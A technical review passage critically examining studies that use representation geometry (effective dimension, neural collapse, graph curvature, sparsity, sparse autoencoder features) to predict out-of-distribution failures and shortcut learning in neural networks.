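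The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two classes have $D_{\text{eff}}=5$, $R_{\text{eff}}=1$ and $\Psi_{\text{eff}}=1$, so $N_{\text{crit}}=5$. Halving the radius would reduce $N_{\text{crit}}$ to 2 if the utility stayed at 1. If $N_{\text{crit}}$ only falls to 4, the utility must have dropped to 0.5, because much of the shrinking did not improve separability. As classes shrink to points, the radius goes to zero but $N_{\text{crit}}$ levels off, so the utility also goes to zero.

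A low effective dimension makes the training classes *easier* to separate. If it does harm, the harm has to appear on some other task.

### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Chou and colleagues looked for that harm in networks trained from scratch on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each combination of architecture and optimiser, they did 48 training runs, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks they analysed had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its penultimate layer to recognise new classes, either the hundred in CIFAR-100 or those in a subset of ImageNet shrunk to the same image size. They tried to predict the probe's accuracy on test images of the new classes.

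Chou and colleagues report correlations for 18 markers in 16 settings that differ in architecture, network size, optimiser and new dataset. The table gives the range of correlations for eight of the markers, measured on CIFAR-10 test images. Numerical rank is the number of directions in which a class's variance is at least a thousandth of its maximum.

| Marker | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
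|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Within-class distance | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Effective dimension and utility both had a substantial positive correlation with transfer in every setting. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, an earlier version of the work, correctly says that more compressed classes go with worse performance on new classes, but one sentence on the study's conference poster reverses the direction. Measuring the markers on training images gave similar results.

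The median correlation for test accuracy does not show how much the relationship depended on the optimiser. Among VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, the correlation was −0.96, so networks that did better on CIFAR-10 tended to transfer worse. With AdamW, it was +0.41 for the same architecture. The correlation for NC1 also changed sign, from 0.87 with SGD to −0.50 with AdamW. Testing either marker with only one of these optimisers would therefore have led to a wrong conclusion about how it behaves with the other.

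The ordinary participation ratio predicted performance on new data nearly as well as the effective dimension. Their correlations differed by less than 0.2 in 14 of the 16 settings, all but VGG-19 and EfficientNet with AdamW. Most of the predictive signal therefore seems to come from how many directions a class varies in, and the anchor points seem to help mainly where the participation ratio fails.

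Chou and colleagues chose their two markers after seeing how all 18 performed, so the sweep is exploratory. Also, untrained networks have very high effective dimension but transfer poorly, so a high value is a good sign only among networks that have already learned the original task about equally well.

### Collapse and rank across layers

Earlier work on collapse and transfer mostly compared the layers of a single network. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained VGG-17 on a hundred ImageNet classes. For each layer, they measured how well a probe learned new classes (transfer) and how well the layer's output distinguished images of new classes from images of familiar ones (detection). Layers with stronger collapse tended to have better detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60).

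Both correlations make sense. If every familiar class occupies a tight cluster, an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside all of them, which can make new classes easier to detect. But collapse also removes the differences within a class, such as a dog's breed or pose, that a probe would need for a new task, so a compressed network can be worse at learning those new classes.

Depth is a confound here, because later layers are both more collapsed and more specialised. Comparing two training recipes partly avoids this problem. Batch normalisation and group normalisation are two ways of rescaling activations during training. Replacing the first with the second raised NC1 in the same part of VGG-17 from 1.40 to 2.18. The average probe error on eight new datasets fell from 52.0% to 41.9%, while the error on the original classes barely changed (12.5% and 12.6%). This is closer to an experiment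 on collapse, although changing the normalisation method affects more than collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan also added a penalty that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, and this too reduced collapse and improved transfer.

In the "tunnel effect", a network's last layers compress their input and lose information useful for new classes. Earlier studies had linked this loss to a falling numerical rank. The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, measured it in 64 networks with 8,604 linear probes. For each network, they divided the penultimate layer's probe accuracy on new classes by the best layer's. The ratio was under 80% in 39 networks and at least 95% in only four.

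More training classes, higher image resolution and data augmentation (random crops and flips) all weakened the tunnel. Augmentation alone raised the average share from 64% to 78%. Of the widely used networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 32-by-32-pixel images, is therefore close to the worst case, and a marker that works there might have little to detect in larger networks.

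### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues tested larger networks. The PyTorch library offers 20 image architectures with two sets of trained weights each, an older v1 and a newer v2 with higher ImageNet accuracy. Their rule was to prefer the set with both higher effective dimension and higher utility on ImageNet images, and to choose neither unless both differences exceeded the combined standard errors of the two estimates. To get those estimates, they drew two classes at random 100 times, with 50 images from each class.

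They then trained linear probes on nine new datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. Across the 14 pairs listed with a verdict, the rule picked the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The poster adds a fifteenth pair, ResNeXt, which brings the total to 97 of 135 (72%). Three pairs show how much the results varied. Each cell gives v1, then v2, with accuracies in per cent.

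| Architecture | Effective dimension | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Aircraft | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 11.4, 9.2 | 77.0, 79.7 | 54.0, 40.5 | 40.4, 23.0 | 8 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 9.2, 10.6 | 78.5, 81.6 | 42.3, 47.5 | 27.6, 28.0 | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.9, 8.3 | 85.7, 88.6 | 85.5, 88.9 | 46.9, 55.2 | 1 of 9 |

For comparison, Chou and colleagues report that ID accuracy was right in only 37% of the 180 comparisons across all 20 architectures. In the 126 where the rule was conclusive, ID accuracy was right in about 40, or 32%.

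The rule's advantage over ID accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because ID accuracy always favours v2, and v2 usually transferred worse. Always choosing the older weights, without considering geometry, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The rule's seven extra successes all come from Wide ResNet, the only listed pair where it preferred v2. The test therefore shows convincingly that higher ImageNet accuracy is a bad guide to transfer between these weights, but gives much less evidence that effective dimension can identify which networks are the exceptions.

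The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. Eight of the 14 pairs belong to one family, RegNet, where the rule was right 58 times out of 72. On the three vision transformers it was right 12 times out of 27, slightly worse than chance. Unlike in the other pairs, the transformers' "v1" is a network pretrained on other images with only a new output layer fitted to ImageNet, while their "v2" had all its layers fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning compressed the classes of the largest transformer, yet it improved transfer to seven of the nine datasets.

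For most other pairs, v2 came from a different training recipe, in some cases with label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident. Kornblith and colleagues had found that the loss function affects how tightly each class clusters and how well the features transfer. Effective dimension may partly reflect which recipe produced the weights.

Other geometric markers and combinations, including NC1, numerical rank, within-class distance and participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76% in the same kind of test, and some did slightly better than the pair of dimension and utility. Chou and colleagues treat this as evidence for geometry in general rather than for one best marker. When they fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars instead of training probes, networks starting from the v1 weights sometimes learned faster at first, but both versions ended at similar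 accuracy.

### Is over-compression shortcut learning?

Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and utility as a sign that the network relies on a smaller set of features and uses them inefficiently. They say this agrees with accounts of shortcut learning, and give the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. None of their experiments tests this interpretation, though it is plausible, since a network that found one easy cue might well discard everything else.

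They never manipulated a spurious feature or measured reliance on one. They measured how well a probe performed on new classes, not whether a shortcut failed. Because the probe replaces the output layer, its performance depends on what information the hidden layer kept, whether or not the original output layer used it.

A network can transfer badly without relying on a shortcut. Suppose the images in each class vary in ten properties unrelated to the label, each coded $\pm1$ and independent of the others. Network A encodes the core feature and all ten properties, and network B encodes the core feature and only one of them. In both, the output layer uses only the core feature, so neither network relies on a shortcut. The participation ratio within a class is 10 for A and 1 for B. If a new task depends on one of the ten properties, chosen at random, a probe on A is always right, while a probe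 on B is right 55% of the time on average.

Suppose a network C has the same hidden layer as A, but its output layer also uses the third property, say the background. C has the same dimension and utility as A and transfers just as well, but it relies on the background. A marker computed from hidden representations would flag B but not C, the opposite of what a test for shortcuts should do.

Some evidence from real networks also conflicts with this pattern. When Wang and colleagues supplied the shortcut separately during training, the classes collapsed *further* and accuracy without the shortcut improved. The pattern also did not extend to corrupted images when Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same ten classes with added noise, fog, blur and similar changes. The original output layer could classify these images, so no probe was needed. Ordinary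 test accuracy was the best predictor there, though not for every corruption, and the geometric patterns differed between types of corruption.

Corruptions keep the original classes and output layer, as a change of background in Waterbirds would, although they are not shortcuts either. If compression were a general sign of reliance on fragile features, it should predict at least some of these failures consistently. Chou and colleagues leave a rigorous connection to shortcut learning for future work. The natural test would be to train many networks on a dataset such as Waterbirds so that they have similar ID accuracy but rely on the background to different degrees, then compare their effective dimension with their worst-group accuracy.

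### Neighbour graphs and their curvature

Hazratian and Zia kept the classes the same and looked at how the points within each class connect to each other. Their method works as follows:

1. Scale the representations to length 1 and draw the same number from each class.
2. Within each class, join two points if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. Give the link between points $i$ and $j$ the weight $w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)\right)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its $k$-th neighbour.
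3. Compute one measure of the whole graph and one of its individual links, then average each over the classes.

The global measure uses the normalised Laplacian, $L=I-S^{-1/2}WS^{-1/2}$, where $W$ holds the link weights and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with each point's total weight. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ describe how well connected the graph is, and the measure adds up their logarithms, leaving out zeros:

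$$\tau=\sum_{\lambda_i>0}\log\lambda_i .$$

Hazratian and Zia call this quantity, $\tau$, the log-determinant or torsion. They interpret a high value as a sign that the class is tangled, with many alternative routes between points. A chain of three points with equally weighted links has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, so $\tau=\log 2=0.69$. Joining its ends with another link of the same weight forms a triangle with eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5, which raises $\tau$ to 0.81.

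The local measure is Ollivier–Ricci curvature. For each point $u$, let $\mu_u$ spread one unit of mass over its neighbours in proportion to the link weights. Let $d$ be the distance along the graph, and $W_1$ the least average distance the mass must travel to turn one such distribution into another. A link between $u$ and $v$ then has the curvature

$$\kappa(u,v)=\frac{d(u,v)-W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)}{d(u,v)}.$$

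A link has high curvature when the two points it joins share most of their neighbours. In the chain of three, every link has a curvature of 0. In the triangle, half the mass is already in place and the rest moves one step, so the curvature is 0.5. Hazratian and Zia expect robust networks to have low log-determinants and high curvature, but the triangle has a higher log-determinant and higher curvature than the chain, so the two criteria can conflict.

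The experiment used checkpoints saved while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At each checkpoint, the log-determinant and curvature were computed from ordinary CIFAR-10 images and compared with accuracy on shifted data, such as CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.88 for the log-determinant and +0.68 for curvature. Both correlations grew stronger as corruptions became more severe.

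Two much simpler measures had stronger correlations, −0.91 for the feature norm (the length of the representation vectors) and +0.93 for anisotropy (how unevenly the representations spread over the available directions). The graphs may still be easier to interpret, but on this evidence they aren't better predictors. The comparison is rough, since the reported p-values imply about 45 checkpoints for the log-determinant and only about 21 for curvature.

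### Training time as the common cause

All these correlations come from checkpoints of a training run, so training time confounds them. As training continues, accuracy on shifted images tends to rise, and many properties of the representation drift steadily in one direction. Any two quantities that change steadily with time will have a strong rank correlation, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Even a plain vector length reaches −0.91, as one would expect if training time accounted for much of the correlation.

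None of the three geometric scores selected a better checkpoint than the rule "take the last checkpoint". The last saved checkpoint, from epoch 199, had the highest accuracy on shifted CIFAR data, at 89.8%, and selecting by log-determinant gave the same checkpoint. Selecting by curvature alone gave epoch 60, with 71.3%. A combined score, the standardised log-determinant minus the standardised curvature, gave epoch 160, with 86.3%. To show that geometry adds information, one would have to compare finished networks from different runs, or at least remove the effect of epoch and ID accuracy from the correlations.

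Hazratian and Zia ran several controls, but none addresses training time. Shuffling the class labels, shuffling the features or rewiring the links while keeping each point's number of neighbours made the correlations vanish or change sign. Rotating the representations preserved the correlations because rotation leaves every distance unchanged. These controls show that the measures don't just reflect the number of links and that the signal depends on how real classes are arranged, but this arrangement also changes during training.

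Some of the reported numbers do not fit the definitions either. No eigenvalue of a normalised Laplacian exceeds 2, so each adds at most 0.69 to the log-determinant. The heat trace in the same table, $\sum_i e^{-0.1\lambda_i}$, is about 245 for $k=15$, which implies fewer than 300 points per class and a log-determinant of at most about 207, but the table gives 1,002. Hazratian and Zia may have used a different matrix, in which case the measure could depend partly on the number and weight of the links. The second-smallest eigenvalue is also practically zero in every row, so the class graphs are in separate pieces. Hazratian and Zia interpret the log-determinant as a count of the ways to connect all the points without loops, but this interpretation does not apply to a graph in pieces.

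A second test used Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images from other classes. The correlations were again strong, at −0.77 for the log-determinant and +0.85 for curvature. But selecting by log-determinant gave epoch 20 this time, although Hazratian and Zia say that they used the same checkpoints and computed every measure from CIFAR-10 images alone. A selection rule that doesn't use the new data should give the same checkpoint in both tests, so the second test adds little evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

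### Old classes and new classes

The two main findings could both be right. To recognise the same ten classes in new photographs, a network needs to keep those classes well separated, and variation within a class is mostly a nuisance. But a probe learning a hundred new classes from frozen features needs some of the variation that the old task could ignore. In the example with ten properties, networks A and B are equally good at the original task however those properties vary, but only A supports new tasks that depend on them.

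Chou, Le and colleagues observed both patterns in a single set of networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and varied a factor that controls how fast the hidden layers learn compared with the output layer. At low values the hidden layers barely change (lazy learning), and at high values they adapt to the task (rich learning). As learning became richer, accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose until the factor reached about 0.1, but dropped sharply at around 1.

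In that last range, the same change in training made networks better on corrupted images of old classes and worse on clean images of new ones. Because these two kinds of "OOD performance" move in opposite directions, no single geometric measurement could predict poor performance on both. It also matters that Chou and colleagues compared finished networks with similar ID accuracy, while Hazratian and Zia followed one network as it improved.

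The two studies also measure different geometric quantities. A neighbour graph built from scaled representations records which points are close to each other, and it could look smooth whether a class has two dimensions or ten. A low log-determinant is therefore not the same as a low effective dimension, although both studies describe such classes in similar words, as "simpler" or "compressed".

### Dimension and the number of classes

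The relationship between dimension and accuracy can change sign even without new data. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) measured dimension as the participation ratio of the final representations, with all classes pooled. Across 52 pretrained ImageNet networks, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was 0.67 on ImageNet images and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images, after controlling for the number of parameters. Across eight language models fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the correlation was −0.96 before controlling for the number of parameters.

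A likely reason is the number of classes, since full collapse brings the pooled participation ratio to one less than that number. For ImageNet that is 999, so a network that separates more classes cleanly will tend to have a higher dimension. For two classes it is 1, which fits the film-review models well, as the most accurate had a dimension of 1.27 and the least accurate 4.43. For three classes it is 2, and the best of four models on such a task had a dimension of 1.89 and the worst 5.21. Yadav instead treats high dimension as richness in image networks and low dimension as successful compression in text classifiers. The number of classes would give both patterns a single explanation, though Yadav did not vary it to test this.

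Yadav's interventions also show that a change that raises dimension can lower accuracy. Adding random noise to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 raised the pooled dimension from about 10 to nearly 230 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Across three networks and several noise levels, larger increases in dimension were associated with larger losses in accuracy. Keeping only the 16 strongest of the ResNet-18's 512 directions left its accuracy almost unchanged. These experiments measured accuracy on the original classes, so the discarded directions might still have been useful for new ones.

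## Sparse activations and sparse features as signs of a shortcut

A representation is sparse if only a few units are active for any one input. In the main experiment on whether sparsity is a sign of a shortcut, sparser activations were associated with *less* reliance on the shortcut. One might expect the opposite, because a coloured patch or a water background is easy to detect and so might need few units. But a layer that represents the birds themselves can be just as sparse. For example, a layer with one unit for waterbirds and one for landbirds is exactly as sparse as a layer with one unit for water and one for land.

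### Sparsity at different learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained the same networks on biased data many times while varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Six of their datasets have a planted shortcut:

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Bias-conflicting training examples |
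|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | odd or even number of 1s in a long string | the same for a shorter string | 10% |
| Moon-star | shape | position in the image | 10% |
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | left digit | brighter right digit | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | object in a photograph | accompanying digit | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of corruption | 10% |

For simple fully connected networks, they raised the share to 25% on the last two datasets, which are harder. They also used CelebA and Waterbirds. Most networks trained at a constant learning rate until they classified every training example correctly.

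The share of active units counts a barely active unit the same as a strongly active one. Barsbey and colleagues therefore measured compressibility. For a representation $h$ with $p$ units, it is

$$1-\frac{\min_{y}\lVert h-y\rVert_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2},$$

where $y$ may have non-zero values in at most a tenth of the units. The best $y$ keeps the largest tenth of the activations and sets the rest to zero. For example, if one of ten units has activation 3 and the other nine have 1/3, no unit is at zero, but the compressibility is 0.68. If all ten are equally active, it is only 0.05.

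To measure the use of core features, they computed a class-selectivity index for each unit. Let $m_{\max}$ be the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, $m_{\text{rest}}$ its average for the other classes, and $r$ the share of the first class's examples on which the unit is active at all. With a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero,

$$\mathrm{CSI}=r\,\frac{m_{\max}-m_{\text{rest}}}{m_{\max}+m_{\text{rest}}+\varepsilon}.$$

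A unit that is active on 80% of 7s, with an average activation of 2 for 7s and 0.5 for other digits, scores 0.48. The index reflects core features only on test data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A unit that responds to red has about the same average activation for every digit in that data, so it scores close to zero. On the biased training data, the same unit could score as highly as one that recognises a digit.

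The next table gives the lowest and highest values over all learning rates. All accuracies are percentages. The CelebA row gives worst-group accuracy, and the other rows give accuracy on test data where the shortcut doesn't help. The Swin Transformer is the largest network with published ranges on natural images.

| Dataset, network | Accuracy | Compressibility | Class separation $R^2$ | Average CSI |
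|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, fully connected | 55.3–85.7 | 0.33–0.68 | 0.01–0.14 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5 | 0.38–0.53 | 0.21–0.64 | 0.38–0.63 |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-18 | 85.4–95.6 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.49–0.78 | 0.47–0.60 |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.17–0.68 | 0.15–0.39 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, fully connected | 35.2–35.4 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.11–0.14 |
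| CelebA, Swin Transformer | 40.9–48.2 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.06–0.16 | 0.12–0.31 |

In Barsbey and colleagues' plots, all four quantities generally rise with the learning rate, although the lowest and highest values in a range need not come from the lowest and highest learning rates. The effect on accuracy is often large, but it is almost zero for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR.

Class selectivity adds little to accuracy as a test, since measuring it requires test data without the bias. Compressibility can be measured without labels, so it would be a more useful warning sign, but no fixed threshold works. On Double MNIST, every ResNet-50 was less compressible than every ResNet-18, yet the best ResNet-50 was 95.7% accurate and the worst ResNet-18 only 85.4%. The size of a change in compressibility is also a poor guide. On CelebA, compressibility more than doubled, but worst-group accuracy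 rose by only 7 points.

### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network tends to follow the shortcut whatever the learning rate, so it gets bias-aligned examples right and bias-conflicting ones wrong. Large steps then make the weights grow quickly, and the output scores with them. Suppose there are two classes, and every bias-aligned example has a margin of $k$ and every bias-conflicting example a margin of $-k$, without dividing by the length of the weights. The cross-entropy losses are

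$$\log(1+e^{-k})\quad\text{and}\quad\log(1+e^{k}).$$

If 2.5% of the examples are bias-conflicting, they contribute 10% of the total loss at $k=1$ and 95% at $k=5$. Their share of the gradient with respect to the scores rises from 7% to 79%. The rare examples therefore get more weight as the scores grow, even though nobody has labelled them as bias-conflicting. With small steps, the scores grow slowly, and the network can memorise the bias-conflicting examples one by one while keeping the shortcut.

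In their work on neural collapse, Wang and colleagues argued that the clusters are too stable to change by the time bias-conflicting images gain influence. Large training steps might still disrupt them. In a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST at a high learning rate, nearly all the units that responded more to the digit than to its colour after about ten steps still did so at the end of training. Units that responded more to colour were much less likely to continue doing so.

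Across learning rates, accuracy without the shortcut correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from bias-conflicting examples during training. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the learning rate affects both quantities. Barsbey and colleagues also tested an alternative suggested by Puli and colleagues, that large learning rates bring the margins closer to equal. On Double MNIST, the average loss on bias-aligned examples was 0.95% of that on bias-conflicting ones at a low rate and 0.0007% at a high rate. The losses were further apart at the high rate, which counts against the alternative.

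### The learning rate as a common cause

This mechanism does not involve sparse activations. The learning rate changes both sparsity and reliance on the shortcut, so the two can be correlated without either affecting the other. Barsbey and colleagues also regard sparsity as a by-product of large learning rates, because some learning rates were large enough to improve accuracy but too small to make the activations sparser. A test based on sparsity would miss the improvement at those rates.

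In their comparison of training methods, they varied something other than the learning rate and measured prunability, the share of its accuracy that a network keeps when they remove between 10% and 90% of its units, averaged over the amounts removed. When they trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR with ASAM, a method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, prunability reached 0.77, but no network was more than 34.1% accurate. Changing the batch size instead (the number of examples per training step) gave up to 46.2% accuracy, although prunability never exceeded 0.53. Prunability isn't the same as sparse activations, and it overstates the compressibility of weak networks, which have less accuracy to lose before they reach chance. Still, the results show that a more compressible network can be less robust.

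The learning rates in the study also stop where training diverged or test accuracy fell by more than 25% in any run. Networks damaged by higher rates might also be sparse, if many of their units stopped responding, but they would not be robust. A better test of sparsity as a diagnostic would hold the learning rate fixed, vary the share of bias-conflicting examples, and check whether sparsity tracked reliance on the spurious feature.

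These results don't contradict Chou and colleagues' finding that networks with compressed class manifolds do worse on new classes, because the representations of a class can be sparse without having few dimensions. Suppose ten images of a class each activate only one of ten units. The participation ratio of the class is 9 if each image activates a different unit to the same degree, and 1 if they all activate the same unit to different degrees.

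### Sparse features that overfit

Sparse features can also make a network generalise worse. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) compared lazy learning with feature learning, another name for rich learning, in fully connected networks. They use "sparse" in a different sense, to mean that after feature learning even a very wide network behaves as if it had only a limited number of distinct units, at most roughly in proportion to the number of training examples.

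A function built from few units is less smooth. For a very smooth target function on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, Petrini and colleagues predict that the test error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number $n$ of training examples, where

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{2(d-1)+2}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{(d-1)+3}{d-1}.$$

For $d=5$, the exponents are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 with lazy learning but only about 56 with feature learning. The formulas come from scaling arguments, which simulations supported. On three image datasets, fully connected networks also did better with lazy learning, and their outputs changed less when the images were slightly deformed.

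This counter-example applies when the right answer stays the same, or changes smoothly, under transformations that the architecture cannot represent with a few units. Small deformations of an image are likely to be such a case for fully connected networks. Feature learning helps when the answer depends on only a few directions in the input, and modern image architectures usually benefit from it too. Petrini and colleagues measured ordinary test error, so their result is a reason not to equate sparsity with good generalisation, but it is not evidence about shortcuts.

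In language models, sparsity may instead reflect how familiar an input is. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that a model's last hidden state becomes sparser as inputs move further from familiar data. It proposes that this happens because training gradually makes the representations of well-learned patterns denser. Bias-conflicting examples are rare in training, so they might have sparser representations even in a model that ignores the shortcut.

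### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Individual units are hard to interpret, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses a representation using many more units, called features or latents, of which only a few are active at a time. An encoder turns the representation $h_i$ of input $i$ into a long list of feature activations $z_{ij}$, and a decoder uses them to produce a reconstruction $\hat h_i$. A common version minimises

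$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_j |z_{ij}|$$

over $M$ inputs. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. People then label a feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it most, or have a language model do so.

The number of active features depends heavily on the penalty $\lambda$, so it is not a natural warning sign. Knowing which features are active is more informative. For example, if a classifier for toxic comments depended on a feature for the names of religions, a person could see the problem without having suspected it in advance.

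### Visibly spurious features in probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such features on 113 text-classification datasets. They ran each text through a language model, mainly Gemma 2 9B, and passed the representation of the last token through an SAE. They then trained a linear probe on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes on the model's own activations.

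Some of the best features had no obvious connection to the task. One that responds to strings of numbers identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. Another, which responds mostly to full stops and other punctuation, distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82. This led the researchers to discover a flaw in the dataset, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

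An ordinary probe could have revealed the same flaw. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran one on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Automatic labels can also make a good feature look spurious. One feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". All these features show what a probe can use to predict a dataset's labels, but they don't show that the language model itself relies on punctuation.

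Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on eight datasets with shifted text, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. To check whether spurious features were responsible, the researchers had another language model rank eight features by relevance on three tasks. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and apparently lowered it on the third. The drop caused by the shift was much larger than these gains, so the researchers concluded that spurious features were not the main cause.

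A feature's label can also hide a shortcut. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the relevant feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The English wording is a shortcut by the definition used so far, since it predicts the correct class in training but not in French. The feature was labeled "mentions of living rooms", so a person checking feature labels for shortcuts would have approved it.

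*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that shortcuts in SAE features may come partly from how SAEs are usually trained. Masking during training raised the accuracy of probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, by about 2 percentage points, and also improved results on shifted data.

### Active features when the prompt changes

If a shortcut shows up as a change in the active features, detecting it requires knowing how much those features change for harmless reasons. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this with 27 SAEs in eight language models. They altered each of 1,000 prompts in six ways that left a target phrase unchanged, then compared the features active at the end of that phrase. They defined overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active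 in either.

They also trained linear classifiers on SAE features from two of the models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. The last two columns show how often each kind of alteration changed a classifier's decision.

| Alteration | Overlap of active features | Changed decisions, Gemma | Changed decisions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
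| Competing task added, to be ignored | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Wrapper such as "Restate and answer" | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Format wrapper such as "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Minor word replaced | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

If 60 features are active before and after the change, an overlap of 0.38 means that about 27 of them have been replaced. An irrelevant sentence therefore replaces nearly half the active features, while small edits, the closest thing to typing errors in the study, replace far fewer. Yet for Llama, the irrelevant sentence changed hardly more decisions than extra punctuation did. (The overlaps are averages over all 27 SAEs and come from different prompts, so the comparison is rough.)

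A large change in the features is thus weak evidence of a change in the output. Mei and Ma measured the average size of the feature changes that recurred in the same direction. This size had a correlation of only 0.12 for Gemma and −0.03 for Llama with the classifier's loss of margin. The margin on the unaltered prompt predicted far better which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong after alteration, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.90.

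The classifier's weights explain the difference, since even a large change in a feature with no weight leaves the score unchanged. Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features per prompt that changed strongly and consistently. Resetting these features to their original values inside the classifier corrected 72% of its errors on altered prompts in both models. Much of the classifier's sensitivity to wording therefore comes from a small set of features. But the classifier is a probe that Mei and Ma trained, and they did not test whether the language model's own answers depended on the same features.

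In Gemma, added context and wrappers reduced the margin of benign prompts by 0.34 more than small edits did. For harmful prompts, the same difference was −0.37, so relative to small edits, the added context and wrappers pushed both kinds of prompt towards "harmful". This consistent push is closer to reliance on a spurious feature than the overlap is, because it affects the model's output.

### Ranking features by a known shortcut

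When researchers know the shortcut, they can look for the features that encode it and switch them off. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this to compare autoencoders. In one example, a classifier learns to predict a person's profession from data in which profession correlates with gender. The benchmark then sets the gender features to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data. A high score means the autoencoder has separated profession from gender well.

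Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same idea to repair image classifiers. They train an SAE on the penultimate layer and correlate each feature's activation with the presence of the shortcut in a small set of labelled images. They then zero out the 1% of features with the highest correlation, reconstruct the representation, and pass it to the original output layer. The table compares this method's worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with that of deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues.

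| Network and dataset | No repair | SAE, 25 labels per group | Last layer, 25 labels | SAE, 200 labels | Last layer, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
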